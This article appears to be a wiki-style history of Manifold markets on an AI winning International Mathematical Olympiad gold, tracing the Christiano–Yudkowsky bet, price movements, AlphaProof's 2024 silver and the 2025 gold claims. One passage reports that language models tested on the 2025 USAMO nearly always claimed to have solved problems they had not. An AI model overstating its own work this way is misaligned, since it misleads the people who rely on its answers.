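# Manifold markets on AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad

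## The Christiano–Yudkowsky prediction and the market built on it

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students from more than a hundred countries try to solve six hard problems. From 2022 to 2025, users of Manifold, a website where people bet mostly play money on future events, traded on whether an AI system would score high enough to earn a human contestant a gold medal. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the site, opened one such market in early 2022. He based it on a disagreement between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two writers on AI risk. Christiano gave the event a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. The market resolved YES in 2025, with Christiano's confirmation.

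### The Olympiad and its medals

Contestants sit two papers on consecutive days. Each paper has three problems and lasts four and a half hours, and the IMO's *Regulations* allow only writing and drawing instruments in the room. Markers give each solution a whole number of points from 0 to 7, and full marks require a complete proof. A perfect total is 42. The IMO says the planned order of difficulty, from easiest to hardest, is 1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6.

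The score needed for gold depends on how well that year's students did. After the marking, a jury of team leaders gives medals to about half of the contestants, with gold, silver and bronze in a ratio near 1:2:3, so roughly one contestant in twelve gets gold. Giving medals to more than half requires a two-thirds vote. According to *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026), the leaders have since 2015 compared the options by the number of medals each would produce, without seeing the scores behind them, to make it harder to vote for their own team's interest. IMO's *Results* list gold thresholds of 24 points for 2021 and 35 for 2025. A machine that gets no partial credit would therefore have needed four full solutions (28 points) in 2021 and five in 2025.

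### How a Manifold market works

Anyone on Manifold can open a yes-or-no question, and other users buy YES or NO shares with mana (Ṁ), the site's play money. A share pays Ṁ1 if its answer turns out to be correct and nothing otherwise. The market price is the price of a YES share, which traders read as the probability of the event.

Chen's market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, stood at 45% at one point. At that price, a trader who believes the true chance is 60% can spend Ṁ90 on about 200 YES shares at Ṁ0.45 each. If an AI wins gold, she collects Ṁ200, a profit of Ṁ110; if not, she loses her Ṁ90. By her own estimate the shares are worth 0.6 × 200 = Ṁ120, so she expects to gain Ṁ30. Someone who thought 45% was too high would buy NO shares at Ṁ0.55 instead. In practice, the YES buyer would get slightly fewer than 200 shares, because her purchase pushes the price up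 as it goes through. According to the Manifold market page, one trader spent Ṁ5,000 on YES and moved the price from 81% to 82%.

The question's creator usually resolves it as YES, NO, or N/A, which cancels the market and undoes the trades. A careful trader therefore forecasts the creator's ruling as well as the event, and in Chen's market the ruling could differ from what actually happened.

### What the two men disagreed about

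Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which both study how to keep advanced AI under control. They disagreed about how abruptly such AI would arrive, a dispute Scott Alexander summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano expected gradual change. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and he thought it would double over some four-year stretch before it ever doubled within a single year. He reasoned that before anyone builds a transformative machine, someone will have built a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Yudkowsky replied that progress may look smooth in hindsight to someone who knows which quantity to plot, but that the abilities people care about appear suddenly, as the first nuclear bomb did. Neither was certain, and Christiano gave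 a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, but the two men found few bets despite the size of their disagreement. Both extrapolated existing trends for the next few years, so their forecasts differed mainly about the last stage of AI development, when nobody could collect on a bet. Christiano was ready to forecast revenue and benchmark scores, but Yudkowsky thought such figures were of little use in predicting when a striking new ability would appear. Yudkowsky did name events he considered likelier if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, such as a developer spending $10 trillion to train one model, but Christiano did not expect that one until after the danger had passed either. Automated theorem proving, the use of programs to find mathematical proofs, was one of the few fields where they disagreed about the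 near future.

### The exchange of November 2021

Christiano first said the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest for machines, was "significantly more than 5 years away". One of its founders, Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research, told Quanta Magazine in 2020 that the Olympiad represented the hardest problems that smart people can learn to solve with some reliability. Under the rules on the challenge's site, the AI would receive each problem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and would have to answer in Lean. It would get 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, with no limit on computing power during those hours, no internet and no partial credit. Its makers would have to release it as open-source software before the first day of the Olympiad. The organisers called these rules a preliminary proposal, and the proposal went no further. In a chat thread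 between Blanc, Buzzard and Rute (2024), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said the idea had been inactive for years.

Yudkowsky answered that he would not be surprised to see a run of headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and then the challenge being met in 2024. Christiano put the chance of that at about 1%. A reader pointed out that forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, gave the challenge about an 8% chance of being met by 2025. That figure most likely came from the question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021). Yudkowsky doubled it to "at least 16%" and said he would have to look into the matter before saying how much higher he would go. The number later used in the bet therefore began as a reaction to a crowd forecast and was not based on a model of theorem proving. When he noticed the open-source rule, he set it aside as a sociological obstacle and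 restated his claim as the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. Traders later argued over that phrase.

Christiano's first estimate for the end of 2025 was less than 4%. He relied on memories of his own Olympiad in 2008 and assumed that gold usually took five full solutions. He then went through the ten Olympiads from 2011 to 2020, imagining how a very impressive automated prover would do on each. The table lists his verdicts beside the official thresholds.

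| Olympiad | Gold threshold | Full solutions needed | Christiano's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 28 | 4 | seems possible |
| 2012 | 28 | 4 | tough but possible |
| 2013 | 31 | 5 | probably not possible |
| 2014 | 29 | 5 | probably not possible |
| 2015 | 26 | 4 | seems possible |
| 2016 | 29 | 5 | probably not possible |
| 2017 | 25 | 4 | tough but possible |
| 2018 | 31 | 5 | tough but possible |
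| 2019 | 31 | 5 | tough but possible |
| 2020 | 31 | 5 | unlikely |

In four of the ten years, four solutions were enough for gold, and he did not rule out an AI managing that in any of those years. A laboratory would also have several attempts, one each summer, and would need only one easy paper. He wrote that he felt bad about his 4% and moved to 8% for gold. He kept 4% for an AI solving the hardest problem of an Olympiad, which he thought was a better test of what machines could not do.

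No news about AI prompted this doubling. Christiano wrote on the Manifold market page in 2025 that he had revised his estimate within the same week. He blamed his first figure on a tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field, and on Yudkowsky having picked out the claim he most disagreed with. He also suspected that he had kept the final number low out of a wish to stay consistent. No favorable paper appeared from 2022 to 2025. The gold thresholds were 34, 32, 29 and 35, so gold required more than four full solutions every year.

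### The February 2022 post

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a theorem prover that had solved two IMO problems and many from American school contests. The announcement prompted Christiano to record the prediction in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The prediction was now about whether an AI built before the IMO could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time controls and similar conditions of the Grand Challenge. He put his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. He kept his probability that an AI would solve the hardest problem below 4%, and he defined in advance which problem that was. Problem 6 counts as the hardest unless it is geometry, or it is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 counts instead.

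Readers disputed the ratio between his two figures from opposite sides. One thought an AI was more likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, because the people who set the paper do not care whether a problem is hard for machines. He noted that problem 3 of 2005 has a one-line proof for a program with the right algebraic routine. Another, a former silver medallist who had sat on the jury of a comparable contest in Romania, thought gold would be much easier. He argued that in 2015 a program with dedicated solvers for geometry and certain types of equation might have scored 35 points without being anywhere near able to solve problem 6. Christiano conceded a good deal to both. In either case, a program could have won Yudkowsky the bet with special-purpose tools and without much general mathematical ability, which limits what a win could prove.

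### Scoring the prediction

Christiano measured the stakes in bits of epistemic credit, the weight one forecaster gains over another by giving the actual outcome a higher probability. Someone who starts with equal trust in both men multiplies each man's weight by the probability he gave to what happened. If an AI wins gold, the ratio shifts towards Yudkowsky by 0.16/0.08 = 2, and log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If no AI does, it shifts towards Christiano by 0.92/0.84 ≈ 1.095, and log₂ 1.095 ≈ 0.13 bit, which Christiano rounded to an eighth. He stood to gain so little because Yudkowsky also thought an AI would probably not win gold.

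Chen restated this as a wager. Each man starts with Ṁ1,000, and Christiano stakes Ṁ333 against Yudkowsky's Ṁ37. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with Ṁ1,333, twice Christiano's Ṁ667. If not, Christiano finishes slightly ahead, with Ṁ1,037 to Yudkowsky's Ṁ963.

Each man stood to gain very little on average. By Yudkowsky's own 16%, his expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bit. By Christiano's own 8%, his was about 0.04 bit. Christiano acknowledged that such updates are slow going and that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better. He also urged Yudkowsky to name a higher probability if he had one, since someone who wants more credit for being right should risk more if he is wrong. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated Yudkowsky's probability as exactly 16%.

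One commenter thought even a single bit of evidence, enough to double Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's, was far too much because neither man had spent great effort on the question. The commenter would have raised Yudkowsky's relative weight by a factor of about 1.05 if Yudkowsky won, and Christiano's by about 1.005 if Christiano did. A second commenter replied that Christiano's factors were correct if the two forecasts were the only evidence, but gave two reasons for updating less. Observers have other evidence about both men that overlaps with this evidence, and the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each, when people wanted to know whose picture of AI was right. Christiano basically agreed with the objection. He wrote that neither he nor Yudkowsky had particularly careful views on the question, moved the claim about doubled weight to a footnote, and added that it would be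 reasonable not to update much in either direction. The objection seems correct, and the history of the forecasts supports it, since one man had doubled a figure from Metaculus and the other had doubled his own within a week.

### What Christiano promised to change his mind about

Christiano committed to larger updates about AI than about how much credit he and Yudkowsky each deserved. If an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) from 25% to about 40%, doubling the odds from 1:3 to 2:3. He would also raise his probability of a hard takeoff, a sudden jump to vastly more capable AI, from 30% to perhaps 50%, slightly more than doubling the odds, because a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social facts set the pace of AI more than the steady scaling of machine learning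 does.

Those are big revisions, and they seem hard to reconcile with Christiano's statement in the same post that the bet was mostly a "brute test" of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it would reveal little about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving, and little about extrapolating trends, since there was almost no trend to extrapolate. A reader can accept that gold by 2025 should shorten one's timelines and still doubt that it could justify raising the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%.

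Christiano said he would make none of these updates for a bronze or silver medal, and would give Yudkowsky no credit for one unless Yudkowsky made a prediction about those medals. He put the chance of "bronze or silver" at perhaps 20%, but said he had not thought about that number at all. If an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction, but by less.

### Chen's market

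Chen announced his market in the comments under the post. He pasted in Christiano's summary as the terms, including Yudkowsky's remark about the end of 2025, and added a rule that the market resolves YES if either man acknowledges that an AI has succeeded at the task. He did not write a corresponding rule for NO. When later asked what would happen if the two disagreed, Chen said on the Manifold market page that one confirmation would be enough, but that he would first wait for them to confer.

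The rule spared Chen from judging proofs and left the decision to the people who knew what they had meant. But it also tilted the market, and one trader complained on the market page that it was "biased to resolve YES", since a single lenient verdict would settle it and two strict ones could not be relied on. Yudkowsky replied to a question on the page that he expected he and Christiano would work out how the debate had settled, and that he hoped they would write it up in enough detail for the market to use.

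The early price was far above either man's forecast. One trader reported buying NO until the price fell from 58% to 40%, and called the trade a steal on the merits. He said he stopped at 40%, five times Christiano's forecast, because the purchase would mostly lock up his money for years unless other traders accepted a lower price in the meantime and he could sell.

The arithmetic supports him. At a price of 40%, a NO share costs Ṁ0.60. A trader who shares Christiano's 8% estimate values it at Ṁ0.92 and expects a gain of 53%, or about 12% a year over nearly four years. At 20%, a NO share costs Ṁ0.80, and the same trader expects a gain of 15% in total, or less than 4% a year. Traders who can repeatedly reinvest the same mana in questions that settle within weeks have little reason to push the price lower. The price in a long-dated market can therefore stay well above the probability its sceptics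 assign, so the 40% price in early 2022 is weak evidence that traders as a group thought gold five times as likely as Christiano did.

Chen agreed that this was a general weakness of long-term markets. He listed possible remedies: small interest-free loans on a user's first bet in a market, larger loans against the value of long-term holdings, side markets on what the price would be at an earlier date, and a fee on idle cash. Manifold adopted loans, and when they returned after an interruption, one trader on the market page welcomed them and placed an order to buy Ṁ10,000 of YES at 70%.

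## What moved the price, from the 2024 silver result to July 2025

In mid-July 2024 a YES share in Chen's market cost about Ṁ0.20. By the end of the month it cost almost Ṁ0.70, because a Google DeepMind AI system had come within one point of the gold threshold. The price reached about Ṁ0.85 the following winter, then dropped to Ṁ0.45 by about 12 July 2025, three days before the next Olympiad. The table separates the prices Manifold recorded from the less exact ones people mentioned in comments.

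| Date | Recorded by Manifold | Mentioned in comments | News at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | – | 58%, then 40% | Chen opens the market |
| July 2024 | up about 20 points | – | A retracted article reports the silver result |
| 25 July 2024 | up about 30 points | – | Google DeepMind announces the result |
| Late July 2024 | – | 69% | Readers debate whether such a result would count |
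| Autumn 2024 | – | 70% | OpenAI has released o1 |
| Winter 2024–25 | a trade from 81% to 82% | 85% | OpenAI has announced o3 |
| February 2025 | YES orders filled at 91% or less | – | DeepMind publishes its geometry paper |
| About April 2025 | 82% | – | Language models have done badly on the US olympiad |
| About 12 July 2025 | 45% | – | No news of a laboratory entering |
| About 18 July 2025 | – | 26% | Still no news |

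### The leak and the announcement

The first report was an online article saying that DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal level. Its publisher retracted it, and the trader who shared the news warned that it might be wrong or might have broken an embargo, but the price still rose by about 20 points. The official announcement, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), came on 25 July. A trader linked to it with the words "It's over", and the price rose by about 30 more points. The Manifold market page prints each price move beneath the comment it belongs to, so the larger rise goes with the announcement, not with the next comment, which was about OpenAI.

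If the two moves did not overlap, the price before the leak was about 19%. The first jump then looks reasonable. Suppose traders expected 69% if the article was true and 19% if it was false. A price of 39% implies that they gave the article about a 40% chance of being true.

DeepMind may not have caused all of the second jump. On the same day, Chen changed the market's title from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". This gave anyone who had thought the old title excluded the 2025 Olympiad another reason to buy YES.

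### How AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 worked

DeepMind's system combined two programs, AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry and AlphaProof for everything else. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean. At each step, a neural network uses the facts established so far and the goals still open to propose next moves and estimate how long the rest of the proof will be. A search program tries the promising moves, and Lean rejects any that are invalid.

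*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaProof. The network learned first from code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps that people had written in Lean. The main stage of training needed far more Lean problems than people had written, so a language model translated about a million problems in ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslation did little harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. The network then trained on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from its own games.

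For the hardest problems, another model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of each problem, some simpler and some more general, and AlphaProof did extra training on them until it could prove the original. On 258 past IMO problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes per problem on one of Google's TPU chips, 44% with twelve hours, and 58% with 500 chip-days of the extra training.

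AlphaGeometry 2 has a symbolic engine that applies a fixed set of geometric rules to the known facts, adds the conclusions, and repeats until nothing new follows. If the engine gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point or line for the diagram. In problem 4 of 2024, it suggested a point E that made a right angle with two existing points, which created the similar triangles the proof needed. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the problem within 19 seconds of receiving it in its own formal language. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system solved 84% of all IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 54% for its predecessor.

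AlphaProof solved problems 1 and 6, both algebra, and problem 2, number theory. Problem 4 brought the total solved to four. AlphaProof did not solve problems 3 and 5, both combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arrangement). The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave each of the four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. The gold threshold was 29, and 58 of the 609 human contestants reached it.

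Only five contestants solved problem 6, so AlphaProof's proof of it attracted the most attention. But problem 3 was the hardest that year under Christiano's definition.

### Whether the silver run would have met the terms

The 2024 silver medal did not settle the bet, but traders needed to know whether a similar run would count if it scored high enough for gold in 2025. Three features of the 2024 run made that doubtful.

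One objection was that people had translated the problems into Lean. This objection is weak, since the Grand Challenge would also have used human translations. Hubert and colleagues also ran an automatic translator as a side experiment, and it correctly translated problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve. In July 2025 Christiano wrote on the Manifold market page that people could do the translating, as long as their version wouldn't meaningfully help a human contestant.

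A more serious complaint concerned problem 6, which asks for the smallest value of a certain constant, with proof. The published Lean statement contained the answer, 2, and one Manifold user argued that the translators had done part of the work. The complaint was mistaken, because no person had given the system the answer. Gowers explained that the system had generated several hundred guesses, ruled many out with simple counterexamples, and worked on the rest. Hubert and colleagues later reported that the translators left a blank for the answer, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model proposed 500 candidates, and AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to disprove each one. This first pass eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to problem 1 and 98% of those to problem 2, but only 7% of those to problem 6.

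The time limit was the strongest objection. AlphaProof took two to three days on each of its three problems, while students had four and a half hours for a whole paper. Under the students' time limit, DeepMind would have finished one solution and scored 7 points.

Some readers thought this hardly mattered, because a company could spread the work over more machines and the terms didn't limit computing power. Fitting 500 chip-days into four and a half hours would take about 2,700 chips, which is plausible given that AlphaProof's main training run used as much computing as 4,000 chips running for 20 days. But the extra training is harder to split across machines, because each round learns from proofs found in earlier ones, so DeepMind would probably have needed a faster method as well as more hardware.

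At a price of 69%, traders evidently thought a solution likely. If that price was a fair probability, Yudkowsky's expected credit was now 0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13 ≈ 0.65 bit, up from about 0.05 bit at his own probability of 16%.

### From 70% to 85%

The price stayed near 70% into the autumn. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that reasons at length before answering, and one trader concluded that winning mathematics contests no longer required specialised training. Another replied that the price was only 70% because of how long AI took to solve the problems. Traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* said an AI could also miss gold if the 2025 problems happened to suit it badly, or if DeepMind decided that another attempt cost too much.

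Optimism grew after OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, in December. Manifold recorded a 7-point rise alongside a comment from a trader, AdamK, asking who would test o3-mini, a smaller version, on the 2024 problems. AdamK thought a gold score should settle the bet at once, provided OpenAI confirmed that the model had never seen the problems. Eric Neyman replied that the AI had to exist before the Olympiad it was tested on, and bought Ṁ10,000 of NO. Christiano then joined the discussion and said he would judge only by the 2025 IMO, the one contest left at which an AI could win the bet for Yudkowsky.

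One trader called the rise to 85% a "pretty crazy vibeshift" from a year earlier. In February a few small orders to buy YES at up to 91% went through, but that limit was the most those buyers would have paid, and the price may never have been that high. The paper on AlphaGeometry 2 came out the same month, and a trader on the Manifold market page presented it as a new advance before he realised that it described the system from the previous July.

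### Why the price fell

By about 12 July 2025, the price had fallen to 45%, and Yudkowsky's expected credit had fallen with it, to about 0.38 bit. The market had some 2,900 traders and Ṁ5 million in trades by then. Traders offered several explanations for the fall, but most do not fit the timing.

The most discussed test used the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest in the same format as the IMO that helps select the American team. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the March 2025 problems to leading language models within hours of their release. Each model tried every problem four times, and former olympiad contestants graded the proofs. All six models in the first round scored below 5%. Their answers nearly always included a claim to have solved the problem, and often treated essential steps as trivial. Companies had trained such models mainly on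 questions with short answers that a computer can check, which rewards a correct answer whether or not the reasoning is valid.

This was evidence against language models winning gold, but the market accepted any kind of AI, and AlphaProof had already scored 28 points at the IMO using a different method. The price does not seem to have fallen sharply after the news. A link on the Manifold market page shows 82%, in a discussion that seems to date from after the scores appeared.

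The scores soon improved. Petrov and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in early April, and it scored about 25%. A DeepSeek model from May reached 30%. One trader suspected that Gemini had seen the problems, since the test came two weeks after the contest, but Petrov and colleagues list it among the models released before the problems were public. Google then reported 49% for Deep Think, an unreleased version of Gemini. The best score had risen from under 5% to about half while the market price of an AI gold medal was falling.

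AlphaProof was weak in combinatorics. With its extra training, it solved 73% of past IMO problems in algebra and 76% in number theory, but only 20% in combinatorics. This weakness justified a price below 100%, but it is a poor explanation for a fall of nearly 40 points, because traders had known about it since July 2024 and the market had still traded at 69% and then 85%. One trader worried that the organisers might deliberately choose problems that are hard for machines, such as contrived two-player games, but nobody had evidence that they would.

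Others blamed uncertainty about how the market would be resolved. A trader on the Manifold market page expected every new model to have trained on the 2025 problems by December, and he did not trust that both Christiano and Yudkowsky would reject a result from such a model. That is a reason to avoid the market, or even to pay more for YES, given the market's tilt toward that outcome.

We can check this explanation against a second Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)*, which covered only the 2025 contest. It set the same time limit for AI as for people, required a report within a month, and did not depend on Christiano's or Yudkowsky's opinion. Its price was 77% in the spring, 51% later, and 38% shortly before the contest. The two markets fell by similar amounts, so doubts about the two men cannot have been the main cause.

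The remaining explanation, which fits the timing best, is that traders thought laboratories might not enter, or might enter and not disclose a failure. DeepMind had published no AlphaProof results on the USAMO or on the Putnam, the leading American university contest, and each month without news made another attempt look less likely. But this silence was weaker evidence than it seemed, because DeepMind had also said nothing before the 2024 Olympiad, when traders who took that as a bad sign sold YES at around 20%.

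### Forecasts before the contest

Greg Burnham, writing for the research group Epoch AI shortly before the contest, also found DeepMind's silence surprising. He gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold if DeepMind released its results. The market price of 45% is consistent with his estimate if traders thought there was about a 64% chance that the results would appear and saw no other route to gold.

Burnham did not think a gold medal would reveal much. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 by applying the given property over and over, in a long case-by-case argument unlike any of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide. He expected it could win gold the same way if the exam had no more than one hard combinatorics problem. Eight of the previous ten Olympiads had at least one, but only three had two as hard as problem 5 of 2024, so he considered AlphaProof a little unlucky that year. The time limit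 did not concern him much either, because engineers can usually speed up a method that works. He was looking for creative problem-solving, and gave AlphaProof only a 5% chance of showing any.

He expected less from general-purpose language models. He put the chance that at least one would solve three problems at 60%, and the chance of a creative solution, or of any solution to problem 3 or 6, at 5%. This was too pessimistic, since both language models that reached gold that month solved problem 3. In a response quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Burnham said he was happy with his predictions overall but had not expected language models to get so good at proofs so soon. He added that problem 3 was unusually easy, since more than 15% of contestants solved it, the highest share for any problem 3 in ten years.

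According to figures that Mowshowitz reproduces, the median crowd forecast for an AI gold medal moved from 2043 in July 2021 to 2029 a year later, 2028 in July 2023 and 2026 in July 2024. The largest revision, of 14 years, came before any AI had performed at medal level. On the stricter question, which required an open-source AI, Metaculus forecasters at one point had a median of 2026, with the middle half of their estimates between 2025 and 2028.

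### The last week

Contestants took the exam on 15 and 16 July. One commenter said the odds of gold fell from about 50% to 26% over the following days, which he attributed to a lack of news, but he did not say which market he meant. Early tests of public models may also have lowered the odds, since the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned only about 32% of the points on the new problems.

Mikhail Samin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reported that the companies cooperating with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing until the 28th. Traders who sold because they had heard no news were therefore reacting to an embargo. OpenAI, which was not part of the agreement, announced a gold-medal score on 19 July, and the price jumped to 93%.

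Samin had bet in 2023, at odds above 70%, that an AI would win gold by 2027, and he now called the IMO markets "incredibly underpriced", especially over the past year. One YES outcome doesn't prove they were underpriced, because events with a 45% chance happen almost half the time, and his own bet allowed two more years. His case is stronger for the final week, when the price fell by about half and the companies that knew the results had agreed not to discuss them.

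## The July 2025 gold results tested against the terms of the bet

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved problems 1 to 5 of that year's Olympiad. Google DeepMind announced the same result for a version of its Gemini model on 21 July. Both scored 35 points out of 42, the gold threshold, and neither solved problem 6. A system that lost a single mark would have missed gold, so it matters who marked the proofs and under what conditions the models wrote them.

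### What each laboratory did

According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in the programmer Simon Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (2025), the model read the official problem statements and wrote proofs in ordinary mathematical language, in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access. In Sequoia Capital's interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, the core of the project team, said they used reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good attempts at a task. Wei had developed a technique for applying it to tasks whose answers a computer cannot easily check. The team also had several agents work in parallel, but declined to explain the methods.

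OpenAI hired former IMO medallists from outside the company to mark the proofs. Three of them read each proof and agreed on its score. Wei called the style of the proofs "a little atrocious", but the team published them unedited.

Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that Google's model also worked in ordinary language from the official problem statements, within the 4.5-hour limit. It explored several possible solutions at once and combined them before answering. Google had given it extra training on theorem proving, access to a curated collection of good solutions to mathematics problems, and some general hints on how to approach IMO problems. Luong and Lockhart do not say whether it could use tools. IMO coordinators, who mark the students' scripts, marked its answers by the same criteria.

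Neither company published its prompts, disclosed how much computing power it used, or explained why its model did so much better than earlier ones. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, the AI critic Gary Marcus saw little reason to assume that these unknown techniques would work on any other kind of problem.

### Christiano's conditions, one by one

Shortly before the contest, on the market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano listed the conditions for conceding the bet. The table summarizes the evidence on each condition.

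| Condition | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| System built before 15 July | OpenAI's word | Unclear, presumed |
| Enough fully correct answers for gold, no partial credit | Shown | Shown |
| 4.5 hours for each day's problems | OpenAI's word | Google's word |
| One submitted proof per problem | OpenAI's word | Google's word |
| No adjustment after seeing the problems | OpenAI's word | Unclear, presumed |
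| Defensible grading | Shown | Shown |

The evidence is strongest for the correctness of the proofs. The IMO confirmed that Google's five answers were complete and correct. OpenAI had no such confirmation, but its proofs are public, and even Marcus accepted that both systems had answered problems 1 to 5 correctly. In the discussion under *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a reader who had checked problems 1, 4 and 5 expected full marks for both companies, although OpenAI's answer to problem 4 included a long stretch that made no progress.

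Christiano had also said that he did not want to quibble over 6 points versus 7. This helped OpenAI, because a strict official marker might have taken off a point for presentation, and under the students' rules OpenAI would then have missed the medal. He planned to be less generous with an answer so unlike a student's that nobody could say how a jury would treat it, for instance because it was enormously long. OpenAI's clipped sentences probably did not raise that problem, since Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) examined part of a proof and found the logic perfectly human, however odd the phrasing.

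The grading caused a public quarrel. Thang Luong, who led Google's project, objected that OpenAI had not followed the IMO's official guidelines (Jackson 2025, *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*). The marking schemes are confidential, so the medallists who graded for OpenAI presumably worked without them. Brown replied to critics that the IMO had invited OpenAI only to a contest in Lean, which it declined, and that nobody had offered it a version in ordinary language. Google had been preparing with the organisers since the previous year, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI and Google outdo the mathletes but not each other*.

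Official marking may also have been less rigorous than it sounds. The coordinator who wrote the perspective described representatives of unnamed companies carrying laptops around the closing party and asking coordinators to mark scripts on the spot. For a student's script, coordinators consult the marking scheme, hear from the team leader, and compare notes with colleagues to keep the marks consistent. The coordinator added that no formal rules governed AI participation. These are fair objections to the word "official", but they do not affect the bet, because Christiano had said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

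No outsider timed either model. Brown said that the organisers posted the problems after the students had finished, his team gave them to the model at about one in the morning, and he went to bed while his colleagues watched it work. Christiano was willing to rely on companies' own statements. If a company gave no running time, he planned to ask for one. If it still gave none and its system seemed to need a lot of computing, he would assume it had exceeded the limit. Both companies stated a time within the limit, so the main objection to AlphaProof's silver-medal run did not apply. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said the IMO could not validate the methods, the computing power, the absence of human help, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

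The rule about a single proof let a system write any number of candidates, as long as the system itself chose which one to submit. The mathematician Emily Riehl objected in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that this resembles several students working separately and then handing in only their best solution. She is right that it makes the comparison with a lone student unfair, but Christiano had expressly allowed it. He ruled out a company making a hundred attempts of 4.5 hours each and reporting the one that won gold. OpenAI's researchers describe one run, and Google did not say how many it made.

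Christiano counted a system as built before the contest only if the software was written, the computers existed, and someone had chosen the version and parameters, so the developers could not adjust anything after seeing the problems. Google's hints are the most doubtful point. The rule would allow general advice written in advance but not advice written with the 2025 problems in view, and even a few words can help a great deal. One commenter under the coordinator's post said he would call it cheating if the prompt for problem 4 contained the number 6. Google called its hints general, but nobody outside the company can check this without the prompts.

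In such cases, Christiano would give the company the benefit of the doubt if the attempt took place less than a week after the IMO and nothing clearly indicated that the company had adjusted its system after a failure. Both announcements came within five days of the second paper, so both attempts met the deadline. OpenAI's haste annoyed the organisers and denied it official marks, but it helped show that the attempt was in time. If both companies had waited until 28 July, the announcement dates alone would not have shown when they ran their models.

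### Tao's objection

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and a former IMO gold medallist, warned against treating AI capability as a single quantity, because it depends heavily on the test conditions. He imagined a team leader who gives the students several days per question, rewrites the questions in a more convenient form, lets all six students work together, and submits only their best answers. If nobody finds a good solution, the leader quietly withdraws the team. Students who might miss a bronze medal under normal conditions could reliably win gold with some of these changes. Tao said he would not comment on any self-reported result whose methods the company had not disclosed before the contest, and added that he did not have a particular company in mind.

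Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the objections were valid but mattered mainly for comparing models. He argued that almost any high-school student would still score zero if given nearly all the advantages Tao described at once. He also considered it fair to run many processes in parallel, since companies can do the same when they use AI.

The bet concerned a threshold, and both systems scored exactly at it, where a small advantage can decide the result, although Mowshowitz is right that test conditions alone cannot turn an incapable system into a gold medallist. The bet therefore depends on which advantages its terms allowed. Christiano had permitted parallel work and the choice of a best candidate, but not extra days. He also wrote that if a hundred companies each made one attempt, a single success would be enough, so quiet withdrawals were not a problem for him either. The remaining advantage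 is the team leader who nudges students towards the right approach, and Google's unpublished hints are the closest equivalent in either test.

Later work with public models makes it less likely that either result depended on hidden help. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a procedure in which a model checks and revises its own solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems this way. Without the procedure, they scored 32%, 21% and 38%, even when the researchers took the best of 32 candidate solutions. The procedure could not have won the bet because its designers had seen the problems, and in one version the prompts suggested induction for problem 1 and analytic geometry for problem 2. But it shows that models already on sale in July 2025 were close to gold.

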